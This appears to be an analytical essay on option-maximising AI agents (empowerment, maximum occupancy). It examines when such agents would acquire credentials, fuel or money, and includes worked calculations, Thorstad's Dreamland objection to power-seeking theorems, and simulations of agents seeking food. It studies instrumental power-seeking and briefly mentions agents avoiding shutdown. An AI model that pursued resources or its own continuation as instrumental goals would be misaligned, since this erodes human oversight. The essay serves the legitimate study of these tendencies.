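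One repair is to count only options that some reasonable person might choose. Jones and Sugden showed in 1982 that this conflicts with the no-choice axiom, under which all single-option sets offer equal freedom. Suppose every reasonable person prefers walking to hopping. Adding "walk" to {hop} then increases freedom, but adding "hop" to {walk} does not. So {walk} offers as much freedom as {walk, hop}, and therefore more than {hop}. Gustafsson, in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, builds a broader challenge from five conditions that should hold if freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake. The designer of an option-maximiser can stipulate the goal without showing that options are valuable, but still has to decide which of these plausible principles to give up.

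### Later tastes and distances

David Kreps, in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), explained the taste for larger menus by uncertainty. People like to keep options open because they don't know what they will want later. Kreps assumed that a menu is at least as good as any part of it, and that an option which improves a large menu also improves the smaller menus inside it. Anyone who ranks menus this way behaves as if they scored a menu $A$ by

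$$V(A) = \sum_s \max_{x \in A} u_s(x),$$

where each $s$ is a taste the person might turn out to have, and $u_s(x)$ is the value of option $x$ under that taste, weighted by how likely the taste is.

Suppose the traveller is equally likely to feel like driving or reading tomorrow. A driver values either car at 10 and the train at 2, and a reader values the train at 10 and either car at 2. One car then scores 6 on average, two cars also score 6, and the train with a car scores 10. Unlike counting options, this method ranks the train with a car above two cars, and it requires no separate judgement about how similar the cars are. The second car would raise the score only if the traveller might come to care about colour.

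Counting options is a special case of Kreps's formula. Suppose the agent has one possible taste for each option, and each taste values its own option at 1 and everything else at 0. $V(A)$ is then the number of options in $A$. An option-counter therefore ranks menus like someone who might later want only the eleventh floor, or only the twelfth, with equal weight on every floor. Those are strange tastes to prepare for, and Kreps's formula gives more sensible answers with more ordinary ones. But the person it describes wants options as a means to satisfying a later preference, so that person is not an option-maximiser.

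Another approach keeps options as the goal and weights them by how different they are. Martin Weitzman's *On Diversity* (1992) starts from the distance between each pair of items. The diversity of a set is

$$D(A) = \max_{x \in A}\big[D(A \setminus \{x\}) + d(x, A \setminus \{x\})\big],$$

where $A \setminus \{x\}$ is the set without $x$, and $d$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest remaining item. A single item scores zero here. If the two cars are 1 apart and the train is 5 from each, the cars score 1, the train with a car scores 5, and all three score 6. Nehring and Puppe, in *A Theory of Diversity* (2002), use attributes instead, and each attribute adds its weight once if at least one item has it. If "runs on rails" and "runs on roads" weigh 4 each, and "red" and "blue" weigh 1 each, the two cars score 6 and the train with the red car scores 9.

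Distances are harder to use than they look. A natural principle holds that, of two options someone could add to a set, the one further from its nearest neighbour in the set adds more freedom. Van Hees proves that this principle can contradict itself. Take holidays of one, two, three and four weeks:

- Start with {1, 4}. The two-week and three-week holidays are each one week from their nearest neighbour, so {1, 2, 4} ties with {1, 3, 4}.
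- Start with {3, 4}. The one-week holiday is two weeks from its nearest neighbour and the two-week holiday is only one, so {1, 3, 4} beats {2, 3, 4}.
- Start with {2, 4}. The one-week and three-week holidays are each one week from their nearest neighbour, so {1, 2, 4} ties with {2, 3, 4}.

The comparisons from {1, 4} and {3, 4} imply that {1, 2, 4} ranks above {2, 3, 4}, but the comparison from {2, 4} implies that they tie. Weitzman's formula avoids the contradiction by violating the principle, since it gives {1, 2, 4} a score of 4 and {2, 3, 4} a score of 3. So coherent diversity measures exist, but someone has to supply the distances or attributes, and these determine whether twenty floors count as twenty options or as little more than one.

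### Buttons that all do the same thing

An agent that counts its actions treats duplicates as extra options, as with the twenty lift buttons that all led to the basement. *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) studies this problem in agents that receive an ordinary reward plus a bonus for the entropy of their actions. In its simplest example, two of three actions lead to the same state. Choosing evenly among the three actions maximises action entropy, at 1.58 bits, but sends the agent to that state two thirds of the time. The entropy of the next state is then 0.92 bits, below the possible maximum of 1 bit.

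They also ran a larger test in a building of four rooms. The agent started in the bottom right corner, and the only reward was in the top left. As they added copies of the action "Right", the standard agent stopped reaching the reward and wandered around near its starting corner, while a version that corrected for duplicates still reached the reward. The standard agent had a reward to offset the effect of the duplicates, but an agent that maximises action entropy alone has only the actions it could take elsewhere.

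Suppose the lobby robot could enter a sealed room with twenty buttons, each of which does nothing. For a maximum occupancy robot with $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the room is worth $\ln 20/(1-0.9) \approx 30.0$, while the lobby with the keycard is worth 18.6. Even with only seven buttons, the room would be worth more than the lobby. The robot would go out of its way to get in, and it would value a key to the room more than the keycard. An empowerment robot would have no reason to enter, because its empowerment there would be zero.

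Baram and colleagues correct for duplicates by adding up the probabilities of all the actions that lead to the same state and treating them as one action. Their agent learns to identify duplicates by training a model to guess, from the states before and after, which action it took. If several actions could explain the same change, they are duplicates. In a deterministic world, the corrected bonus averages to the mutual information between the action and the next state, the quantity that one-step empowerment maximises.

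This helps only if the state description leaves out irrelevant differences. Suppose each button has a lamp that shows whether it was the last one the robot pressed, and the robot's sensors register the lamps. The twenty buttons now lead to twenty different states, so the robot's empowerment in the sealed room is 4.3 bits, more than its two-step empowerment in the lobby without the card. The lamps don't help the robot open or reach anything, but the duplicate correction and empowerment both count the lamp states as different.

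### A room that moves the agent at random

Randomness is a different problem because it produces many distinct futures that the agent can't choose between. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested a maximum occupancy agent in a grid of four rooms, each with food in one corner. The agent lost a unit of energy at every step and died when it ran out. In one room, every action moved the agent to a random neighbouring cell or left it where it was.

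When $\beta$, the weight on unpredictable outcomes, was positive, the agent could find this room attractive, and it spent more of its time there as $\beta$ rose. It spent less time there as the discount factor $\gamma$ increased, and sufficiently long-sighted agents avoided the room. Some of the measured time was not chosen, though, because actions have no effect inside the room, so an agent that has entered can't control when it leaves.

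In a cell away from the walls, the agent has nine actions, so an ordinary room yields at most $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ nats per step. The noisy room yields up to $(1+\beta)\ln 9$, or about 2.9 nats if $\beta = 0.3$, but the agent can find food there only by luck. An agent that enters with a full reserve of 100 units will starve in 100 steps if it finds none. Starvation 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight if $\gamma = 0.99$, but only 0.003% if $\gamma = 0.9$, so a short-sighted agent hardly takes it into account.

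The same group simulated a cart balancing a pole on a track where each push on the right half failed with a fixed probability. Agents with $\beta = 0$ spent less time on the right as the failure rate rose. Agents with $\beta = 1$ spent the most time there at an intermediate failure rate. This fits the formula, because the result of a push is most uncertain when it fails half the time and perfectly predictable when it always fails. For some combinations of $\beta$ and failure rate, the attraction to the right half made agents die considerably sooner.

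If an option is a future the agent could bring about, the random outcomes in the noisy room are not options, so an agent with a positive $\beta$ is partly maximising something else. Its extra attraction to the room also depends on how the designer describes states. If the designer records all the room's cells as one state, the outcome of a move inside the room has no entropy, except where the move might take the agent out. The extra attraction then largely disappears, although the agent's movements are as random as before.

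### Dreamland

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a case in which the conclusion depends almost entirely on the choice of states. An agent must enter one of three regions and can never leave it. Two are small rooms, each with two states beyond the entrance. The third is Dreamland, a large network in which every state is one step from every other. Its states are harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep.

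Thorstad uses this as an objection to a theorem about reward-maximisers, which states that actions that preserve more options are optimal for most reward functions. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that going there is better than choosing either room for most reward functions, so designers could make an agent harmless by telling it about Dreamland.

An agent that literally counts options is even easier to lure into Dreamland, because it has no reward that could make it prefer the small rooms. A Dreamland of 100 states offers 6.6 bits of empowerment at any horizon, compared with at most 1 bit in either room. A maximum occupancy agent also scores Dreamland far higher than the rooms. Neither agent can leave once inside.

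The result changes if the agent can wait outside. Suppose the gate to this Dreamland is in the robot's lobby, and the robot already has the keycard:

| Agent | What it compares | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Counts places one step ahead | 27 from the lobby, 100 inside | Enters |
| Counts places two steps ahead | 129 from the lobby, 100 inside | Stays in the lobby |
| Maximum occupancy, $\gamma = 0.9$ | Discounted variety of its own future actions | Enters with a probability of about 97% at each choice |

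The agent with the two-step horizon keeps its access to Dreamland without using it, like the robot that had the keycard but never rode the lift. It still has a reason to stay near the gate and keep the gate open. If the gate needed a pass, that pass could be valuable to the agent, even though it would only give access to sheep.

The natural reply is that a sensible agent would see that the states in Dreamland are practically the same and treat them as one. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to this reply, but points out that it undermines the original style of argument. If a hundred states can matter no more than one, we can infer little about whether an agent would avoid shutdown from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

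Anyone who gives this reply concedes more about an option-maximiser than about a reward-maximiser. A reward-maximiser can treat two states alike because its rewards make them equally good. An option-maximiser has no such rewards, so it needs another basis for treating states alike. A neutral rule might be to merge states that offer the same further moves. This merges Dreamland into one state, as intended, but it also merges the twenty floors, because from each of them the robot can only stay or ride back down. The keycard is then no longer worth fetching. On the endless grid that Klyubin and colleagues analysed, every cell offers the same moves, so the 61 cells within five steps become one and the agent has no options.

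Someone therefore has to decide which differences matter, by choosing sensors, setting distances, listing attributes or training the system that produces the agent's description of the world. That decision determines much of what the agent will pursue. Suppose the agent has 100 one-pound coins on the uninhabited island, where money buys nothing. If its description records the exact number of coins, it can reach 101 different futures by throwing any number of them into the sea, and each extra coin adds another future. If the description records only what the coins can buy, they add no futures. An agent with either description might save money in a city, but only the one that counts coins would keep collecting them when they could no longer buy anything.

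## When a credential or a resource is worth acquiring

Once a designer has settled which futures count as different, there is a short argument for expecting an option-maximiser to collect credentials and resources:

1. The agent acts to make its count of futures as high as possible.
2. Some acquisitions, such as a degree or a full tank of fuel, raise the count.
3. The agent can foresee this.
4. Therefore the agent pursues those acquisitions.

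The first premise is the definition of an option-maximiser. Whether the premise about foresight holds depends on the agent, and looking far ahead can take a lot of computation. An agent with five moves has to consider about 3,000 action sequences to look five steps ahead, and nearly 10 million to look ten ahead. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment – an Introduction*, describe a shortcut that keeps only the sequences contributing most to empowerment and then extends those. An agent using a shortcut like this could miss the option of getting a degree, because being halfway through medical school looks like any other end state and the agent may discard it before finding out where it leads.

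The argument depends mostly on the claim that acquiring some credentials or resources increases the number of an agent's future options. This claim is false under the most straightforward way of counting options, even though it sounds obvious.

### Nothing new comes within reach

Let $R(s)$ be the set of states an agent can reach from state $s$ if it has unlimited time. If the agent can get from $s$ to $s'$, then

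$$R(s') \subseteq R(s),$$

because an agent in $s$ can always go to $s'$ first and carry on from there. A graduate can become a surgeon, but so can a school-leaver, by way of medical school. If the agent can undo an acquisition, the two sets are identical. If it can't, the set may shrink, because there is no way back to the states it left behind.

Chance changes this only slightly. Passing an exam makes a student more likely to become a surgeon, and failing makes it less so. But the probability under the student's best plan, calculated before the exam, already includes both possible results, so sitting the exam can't raise it on average.

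An agent that counts reachable end states with no time limit has no reason to acquire anything. A credential or resource can be worth acquiring only if the agent has a finite horizon, discounts the future, counts whole paths instead of end states, or risks losing the chance to acquire it later.

### A degree in numbers

Suppose an unqualified agent has five moves at each step. It can take any of four jobs or enrol. Taking a job leaves it unqualified and free to choose again at the next step. Enrolling leads through three study states to graduation, which takes four steps and offers no choices on the way. After graduating, it can choose among 64 graduate jobs at every step, and it can't become unqualified again.

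Suppose also that the agent treats all paths of length $T$ as equally likely, the rule that Mann and Garnett derived. If $N(T)$ is the number of paths open to the unqualified agent and $E(T)$ is the number of those that begin with enrolment, then

$$N(T) = 4N(T-1) + E(T),$$

where $N(0) = 1$, and $E(T)$ is 1 up to $T = 4$ and $64^{T-4}$ after that. The chance of enrolling at once is $E(T)/N(T)$.

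| Path length $T$ | Paths that enrol at once | All paths | Chance of enrolling at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| 2 | 1 | 21 | 4.8% |
| 3 | 1 | 85 | 1.2% |
| 4 | 1 | 341 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 64 | 1,428 | 4.5% |
| 6 | 4,096 | 9,808 | 42% |
| 7 | 262,144 | 301,376 | 87% |
| 8 | 16,777,216 | 17,982,720 | 93% |

As the agent's horizon lengthens, its chance of enrolling falls before it rises. An agent that looks one step ahead enrols a fifth of the time because it sees neither the benefits of the degree nor the costs. With a horizon of four, it enrols less often because it sees all of the studying and none of the graduate jobs. The chance then climbs quickly but levels off at 15/16, about 94%, because some long paths involve taking an ordinary job first and enrolling later.

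Six steps is the break-even point between enrolling at once and never enrolling, since each then allows 4,096 paths. In general, if a credential takes $k$ steps without choices and raises the number of choices per step from $m$ to $M$, enrolling at once allows more paths than never enrolling when

$$T > \frac{k \ln M}{\ln M - \ln m}.$$

If the degree opened only 8 jobs instead of 64, the horizon would have to be longer than 12 steps. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* similarly points out that, for agents with other goals, a state that offers more can be too far out of the way to be worth visiting.

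Maximising the variety of whole paths can produce different behaviour from maximising variety one move at a time. *Localization of maximal entropy random walk* (Burda, Duda and colleagues, 2008) compares two random walkers on a network. The ordinary walker picks evenly among neighbouring nodes, which maximises the entropy of each move. The path-maximising walker moves so that all paths of a given length between two given points are equally likely, which maximises the entropy of whole paths. On a regular grid, the two behave identically. When Burda and colleagues removed a small fraction of the links, the ordinary walker's behaviour barely changed, and it visited a node with a missing link three quarters as often as an intact one. The path-maximising walker concentrated in the largest roughly circular area with no missing links.

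That walker can take a long time to get there. It may first settle in a smaller intact area, because the ground between the two areas offers fewer paths, which Burda and colleagues call an entropy barrier. The four steps of study are such a barrier. An ordinary random walker would enrol 20% of the time regardless of where the course led, while a path-maximiser with a short horizon would almost always stay in the unqualified jobs.

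### The effect of discounting

A maximum occupancy agent has no fixed horizon. If it never enrols and chooses evenly among the 4 jobs, the discounted entropy of its choices is $\ln 4/(1-\gamma)$. If it enrols at once, it gets nothing for four steps and then $\ln 64$ per step, which is worth $\gamma^4 \ln 64/(1-\gamma)$. Starting the degree beats never taking it when

$$\gamma^4 > \frac{\ln 4}{\ln 64} = \frac{1}{3},$$

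which means $\gamma$ above about 0.76.

The logarithm makes the degree less attractive to the agent than it might seem, since a sixteenfold increase in jobs only triples the entropy of each choice. An agent that added up the discounted number of jobs would prefer the degree whenever $\gamma$ was above 0.5. If the degree led to only 8 jobs, the occupancy agent would need a $\gamma$ above about 0.90 to prefer it.

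Of course, the occupancy agent isn't restricted to enrolling now or never. Its best policy mixes all five moves, and solving the Bellman equation gives the chance that it enrols at any particular step:

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Chance of enrolling at each step |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% |
| 0.76 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 75% |
| 0.99 | 93% |

Even the agent with $\gamma = 0.5$ will probably have a degree before long, because it has a 9% chance of enrolling at every step and can't reverse the decision. But its enrolment is weak evidence of a subgoal. If the degree led to one job instead of 64, it would still enrol about 6% of the time, because enrolling is one more way to vary its behaviour. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the same change would nearly eliminate enrolment, so that agent passes the detour test.

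### Waiting forever

Empowerment agents usually move greedily, and *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) notes that such an agent usually has to look more than one step ahead for its empowerment values to be meaningful. The degree example is deterministic, so the agent only has to compare how many different states it could end up in after $n$ steps from each neighbouring state.

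| Horizon $n$ | End states after taking a job | End states after enrolling | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 1 | Takes a job |
| 4 | 8 | 64 | Enrols |
| 5 or more | 72 | 64 | Takes a job |

An agent with a horizon of three steps cannot see the degree. For the agent without the degree, the jump in empowerment that Klyubin and colleagues described comes when the horizon grows from four steps (3.0 bits) to five (6.2 bits). The simulations by Wissner-Gross and Freer also required a minimum horizon.

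A longer horizon makes things worse, however. With five steps, the unqualified agent can reach all 64 graduate jobs, the 4 ordinary jobs, the three study states and graduation, or 72 states in total. If it enrols, it can reach only the 64 graduate jobs at that horizon. So it takes an ordinary job, then faces the same comparison at the next step and takes another. It never gets a degree, partly because the option of getting one later counts in favour of staying unqualified.

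The original argument wrongly assumes that a degree is worth getting if it makes many futures available. Getting the degree also has to leave the agent with more options than waiting would, and an agent that waits can still get the degree. The lobby robot with a horizon of three faced a milder version of this problem, because having the keycard and being able to fetch it scored equally. Getting the degree scores lower than waiting because graduating is irreversible.

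The result is stranger if the agent can drop out for any of the 4 ordinary jobs at any step before graduation and enrol again later. With a horizon of five, every study state then offers 72 end states, the same as an ordinary job, so the agent is indifferent between working and studying. But in its last study state, graduating leads to 64 end states and dropping out leads to 72, so it drops out.

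If an agent can retrace its steps, a long enough horizon makes it indifferent between states. Salge and colleagues consider the maze of 100 cells that Klyubin and colleagues had used. With a horizon of 5 steps, empowerment ranges from about 3.5 to 5.5 bits across cells. With a horizon of 100 steps, the agent can reach every cell from every other cell, so empowerment is $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits everywhere. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because beings that know everything and can do anything see no structure worth acting on. They point out that recording every past action would also make empowerment equal everywhere, because the maze agent has five actions in every cell, even if some of them only bump into walls. The degree example avoids this problem because a student has one action and a graduate has 64.

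### What would end the waiting

One remedy is for the agent to plan ahead and maximise the discounted sum of its *one-step* empowerment. It then enrols if $\gamma$ is above about 0.73. It scores 2.3 bits at every step while unqualified and 6 bits after graduating, so delaying enrolment lowers its total. Summing *five-step* empowerment doesn't lead it to enrol, because it already scores 6.2 bits at every step while unqualified, more than it would ever score with a degree.

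Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, also found that 32-step empowerment was nearly the same everywhere in a small gridworld. Their remedy, discounted empowerment, sums empowerment over every horizon and uses a factor $\lambda$ to give longer horizons less weight. They use the total as the reward for an ordinary reinforcement learner. In the degree example with $\lambda = 0.9$ and no limit on the horizon, an unqualified agent scores 49.6 bits, a new student 43.7 and a graduate 60. A greedy agent would still refuse to enrol, because enrolling lowers its score at first, so the remedy works only when combined with planning. A learner that maximised the discounted sum of these scores with $\gamma = 0.9$ would enrol.

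An agent that counts whole paths also stops waiting, because each step in an ordinary job is one it could have spent choosing among 64 options. For an agent that picks its moves at random, Wissner-Gross and Freer's path entropy over five steps is 8.3 nats in the first study state and 6.2 in an ordinary job, and the study state stays ahead at every longer horizon. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) makes a related criticism of empowerment, describing two states with equal empowerment at every horizon even though one gives the agent more control over the states it passes through. It suggests that measuring control over whole trajectories might fix such cases. It also objects that the horizon is arbitrary and that empowerment ignores the agent's discount rate.

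A deadline would also lead the agent to enrol, though not necessarily in the way a designer hopes. Suppose the agent will exist for 50 steps and counts the states it could be in at the end. It can wait for most of that time without lowering the count. It enrols at the last step that still allows it to graduate and get a job, and then holds a graduate job for exactly one step.

The remaining possibility is that the chance to enrol might disappear. Suppose the course may close before the next step, and will otherwise stay open permanently. If the agent waits, it will have 4 end states left (2 bits) if the course closes and 72 (6.17 bits) if it stays open. Enrolling now guarantees 64 (6 bits). An agent that maximises expected empowerment therefore enrols now if the probability of closure is above about 4%.

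Smaller risks can leave the greedy agent permanently without the course. If the course has a 2% chance of closing at every step, an agent with a horizon of five still waits each time, because by its own count the bonus for keeping everything open slightly outweighs the risk. After 35 steps the course is more likely than not to have closed, leaving the agent with only 4 jobs to choose from for the rest of its life.

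### When investors wait

Economists have a well-developed theory, called real-options theory, of when to give up an option to get something else. Dixit and Pindyck, in *Investment under Uncertainty*, base it on the observation that most investments are irreversible and that firms make them without knowing how conditions will change. A firm that can invest later holds something like a financial call option, the right to buy an asset at a set price, and it uses up that right when it invests.

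Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives a simple example. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 now. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10%. Building now is worth $1,100 in expected revenue minus the $800 cost, or $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth

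$$0.5 \times \left(-\frac{800}{1.1} + \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \frac{150}{1.1^t}\right) \approx \$386.$$

Waiting is better by $86, even though building now would be profitable. If the factory cost less than $642, the year's lost revenue would matter more than the chance to avoid a mistake, and the firm should build at once.

Pindyck also covers a case that looks very much like endless waiting. Let the value $V$ of a project fluctuate at random, and let $\delta$ be the cost of delay, measured as the gap between the yearly return investors require and the rate at which $V$ is expected to grow. This gap can represent income that the firm gives up while it waits, or competitors entering the market. The firm should pay the cost $I$ only once $V$ reaches

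$$V^* = \frac{b}{b-1}\,I, \qquad b = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{r-\delta}{\sigma^2} + \sqrt{\left(\frac{r-\delta}{\sigma^2} - \frac{1}{2}\right)^2 + \frac{2r}{\sigma^2}},$$

where $r$ is the interest rate and $\sigma$ is the yearly volatility of $V$. With $r = 4\%$ and $\sigma = 20\%$, the formula gives:

| Cost of delay $\delta$ | Value at which the firm should invest |
|---|---|
| 8% | 1.4 times the cost |
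| 4% | 2 times the cost |
| 2% | 3.4 times the cost |
| 1% | 6.4 times the cost |
| 0 | Never |

The figure for 4% agrees with McDonald and Siegel, who found that under reasonable assumptions it can be optimal to wait until the benefits are twice the cost. The bottom row matters most for option-maximisers. If an investor loses nothing by waiting, Pindyck notes, "one would never invest", however profitable the project. The greedy empowerment agent with a long horizon also loses nothing by waiting, because another step in an ordinary job does not reduce its count. A maximum occupancy agent, however, loses $\ln 64 - \ln 4 \approx 2.8$ nats for each step it spends choosing among 4 jobs instead of 64.

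The comparison is limited because the widget firm waits to learn what the price will be. If the price were certain to stay at $100, the firm would build now, since building now would be worth $300 and building next year only $273 in today's money. The empowerment agent waits even though it has nothing to learn, because it values the option itself, while the firm values its option for the profit it might bring.

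*Real options and human capital investment* (Jacobs, 2007) applies Dixit and Pindyck's model to higher education. A student can't sell a degree to recover the tuition fees and lost wages, but a school-leaver can work for a year first and find out more about what the degree will be worth. Enrolling immediately gives up that opportunity, so the degree has to raise earnings by more to justify it. Suppose the degree costs $80,000 in fees and lost wages, with no taxes and the same risk and interest rate as the widget factory. To justify enrolling immediately, it would have to raise expected earnings by about $7,300 a year if the student couldn't enrol later, or by about $12,500 a year under Jacobs's formula if they could.

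Education also creates options, which has the opposite effect. Jacobs cites earlier models by Comay and colleagues and by Heckman and colleagues in which each stage of education gives the student the option to continue to the next. People in these models accept lower returns from a stage because they also get the option to continue. Both effects can operate at once, and which is larger depends on how much the student would learn by waiting and how much by starting. Yang (2025) estimates the value of flexible timing in a model of people's whole lives, in which they can start college late or leave temporarily to work. Removing that flexibility in the model cut the total welfare value of college by a quarter.

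### Resources buy time

A degree gives the agent more choices at each step. A resource such as fuel usually gives it more steps at which to choose. Suppose an agent has 4 choices at every step, uses one unit of energy each time, and stops permanently when it runs out. With $E$ units and a horizon of $T$, the number of paths is

$$4^{\min(E,\,T)}.$$

Each extra unit multiplies the number of paths by four until the stock lasts as long as the horizon, after which further units add no paths.

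The same thing happens with end states. On the endless grid, an agent with a horizon of five steps can reach 5 cells with one unit of energy, 13 with two, 25 with three, 41 with four and 61 with five. A sixth unit adds no more. Measured in bits, each unit is worth less than the one before it, because the agent already has more places to go.

Discounting replaces the sharp cut-off with a gradual decline. An agent that already has $E$ units gains $\gamma^E \ln 4$ from one more. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first unit is worth 1.39 nats, the eleventh 0.48 and the fifty-first only 0.007. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the fifty-first is still worth 0.84. So a far-sighted agent wants a much larger reserve than a short-sighted one, but neither wants unlimited energy just to keep going, unlike the usual picture of an agent that accumulates resources without end. A stock that also opened new *kinds* of action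 could keep its value for longer.

The best time to acquire a degree also differs from the best time to acquire fuel. An agent that is going to take the degree should normally take it early, since it then has more years as a graduate. Refuelling early is often wasteful. In the simulations by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, the energy reservoir has a maximum, so an agent that visits a food source when nearly full gains very little. If the supply is reliable and the trip offers no choices, an agent that maximises discounted entropy should roam freely until it has just enough energy to reach the source. Simulated agents that seek food behave roughly like this.

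Uncertainty gives the agent a reason to keep more in reserve. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, place an agent on a grid of 25 cells with food sources in opposite corners. Either source may be empty, and the agent can find out only by going there. It loses one unit of energy per step, and a state with no energy has a value of zero. The corners are eight moves apart, so an agent that finds one empty needs at least eight units left to try the other. The agent's survival can therefore depend on units that would be worthless if the food were certain to be there.

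Money can lengthen the agent's future in the same way, by buying food or fuel, but spending it can also reduce the agent's options. Suppose the agent has a £10 note and a shop sells 20 different items at £10 each. The agent can reach 21 end states in one step, by buying any one of the items or keeping the note. Once it has bought an item, it can reach only one. An agent that greedily maximises the number of end states will keep the note forever, for the same reason that it never graduates. A second £10 note would add no end states at a horizon of one step, since the agent could still buy only one item. At a horizon of two steps, it would raise the count from 21 to 211, because the agent could then buy any pair of different items.

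An agent that counts whole paths treats the same note differently. It can buy one of the 20 items at any of ten steps, or never buy anything, which makes 201 paths. If all the paths are equally likely, it spends the money in 200 cases out of 201, at a more or less random step.

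## What option-maximising agents did in simulations

Most simulations of option-maximisers acquiring resources involve food, which the agent needs to keep moving. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues built several such worlds. Their maximum occupancy agents get no reward for eating, and food is not part of the agents' objective.

### Food in four rooms

The main test used the same grid of four rooms as before, but without the noisy room. Each room has 25 cells. In the runs that Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues mapped in detail, each step on a food source added 10 units of energy to a reservoir that held at most 100. The discount factor was 0.99. Because $\beta$ was zero, the agent maximised only the variety of its own future moves.

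Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared the occupancy agent with an agent that walked at random and a "reward agent", which received a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive, plus a food bonus about 100,000 times smaller. To make the reward agent's behaviour less rigid, they had it move at random 45% of the time. At that rate, it still lived as long as the occupancy agent.

In episodes of 50,000 steps, the occupancy agent entered all four rooms, and it visited every cell unless food restored very little energy. The reward agent spent most of its time around one food source. The random walker died before visiting much of the grid.

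The occupancy agent roamed when it had plenty of energy. When it had only five units left, it headed for food with little or no variation, and close to a source it considered only one move.

Food passes the value test because energy lets the agent keep moving. It also passes the first half of the detour test because the agent gives up options to get it. An agent that considers one move instead of nine gives up $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ nats of variety at that step, or about 11 nats over a five-step walk. A life of free choice among nine moves would provide about 220 nats at this discount factor, so the walk is well worth taking.

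The other half of the detour test is whether the agent stops seeking food once food no longer leads to options. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues weakened that link by changing how much energy the agent could store. Agents with a large reservoir ate rarely, while agents with a small one ate often. Food affects the agent's calculation only through energy, so we can infer that the agent would treat a source that restored none like any other corner. Food therefore passes the detour test.

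It fails the representation test, though, because the agent works from a table of values for 10,504 combinations of location and energy, and nothing in the table stands for "get food".

The contrast with the reward agent is less informative than it looks, because the designers gave that agent an incentive to linger by the food. An agent rewarded only for staying alive would score the same whether it sat by the food or took a safe walk, and the tiny food bonus breaks that tie. The comparison does show that a goal of survival doesn't make an agent roam, whereas a goal of varied moves does.

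### A cat, a mouse and a four-legged robot

In another world the occupancy agent is a mouse that has to get past a cat and dies if the two meet. The arena has an obstacle in the middle, one food source in a corner, and a small home that the cat can't enter. A meal fills the mouse's reservoir, which holds 15 units in the standard version. The cat moves at random, but it is about 55 times as likely to step straight towards the mouse as straight away from it.

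The mouse often approached the cat, led it around the obstacle, and reached the food while the cat was still following. When it had plenty of energy, it preferred to run from the cat, but when it was close to starving, it risked being caught. A reward agent that earned 1 for each step it stayed alive also led the cat around the obstacle, but less flexibly. About 90% of its full circuits were clockwise, while the occupancy agent went each way about equally often.

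Leading the cat away looks like a subgoal that serves another subgoal, since it clears the way to food, which provides energy for later moves. It passes the value test, but it is harder to say whether it passes the detour test, because the occupancy agent values variety and might run circles around the obstacle even if the cat were nowhere near the food. The reward agent's circuits are better evidence that luring the cat helps with survival, because that agent gains nothing from variety. To settle the matter for the occupancy agent, an experimenter could tie the cat up away from the food and see whether the mouse still goes to lure it.

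Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot. Its world is too large to solve exactly, so a neural network learned to control it by trial and error. The robot started with 200 of a possible 400 units of energy and died if it ran out or fell over. After training, it walked directly to a food source and then made random excursions from it. It reached the food much faster than the reward agents did and took more varied routes. One of the five reward agents often failed to reach the food, and the researchers left it out of the analysis, which if anything made the reward agents look better.

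The robot's food-seeking passes the value test, and its straight walk to the food suggests that it gives up variety to get there. But nobody tested what it would do if the food stopped working. Experimenters can recalculate a grid agent's policy exactly after such a change, while a trained network may keep sending the robot to the food until it learns otherwise. The network might also pass the representation test, since the food's position is one of its inputs, but Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues did not examine its internals.

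### When the food may have run out

In the main version of Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's hidden-food world, each of the two food sources has a 20% chance per step of switching between full and empty, so what the agent learns about a source quickly goes out of date. If it finds one source full and walks the eight steps to the other, the first is by then only about 51% likely to be full. The agent can store 30 units of energy, and a meal provides 15.

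The occupancy agent's behaviour changed at around 15 units, half its full reserve. Above that level, it chose among its moves fairly evenly and travelled between the food sources. Below that level, it favoured fewer moves and headed for food.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared it with an active-inference agent. Such an agent acts to reach states it prefers and to reduce its uncertainty about what it can't see. This one preferred all states equally, except that it disliked running out of energy. A setting called the inverse temperature, $d$, controls how consistently it picks the action it rates best. At $d = 0.8$ it lived about as long as the occupancy agent and its choices were about as varied, but it used the grid differently:

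| | Occupancy agent | Active-inference agent, $d = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Time spent on a food source | 26% | 41% |
| Time spent two or more steps from food | 42% | 22% |

The trips are weak evidence of food-seeking, because a well-fed occupancy agent wanders anyway. It is better evidence that the agent's choices narrow as its energy runs low. Food passes the value and detour tests here but fails the representation test, for the same reasons as in the four rooms.

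Moving around also shortens the occupancy agent's life. At $d = 10$, the active-inference agent spent 99.8% of its time on a single source and survived for an average of 4,883 steps, compared with 539 at $d = 0.5$. The occupancy agent lived about as long as the low-$d$ agents, which had the shortest lives. It could have lived longer by staying put, but its discount factor of 0.99 gives anything 500 steps away less than 1% of the weight of an immediate outcome. The objective of an option-maximiser like this one favours survival, but the agent will accept some risk of an earlier death in exchange for more variety now.

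Empowerment agents also sought food, but they behaved differently once they found it. In the hidden-food world, an agent with a horizon of five steps reached one source and stayed near it. The other source was eight moves away, too far for the agent to take into account. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote didn't try a horizon of ten because it would have taken too much computation.

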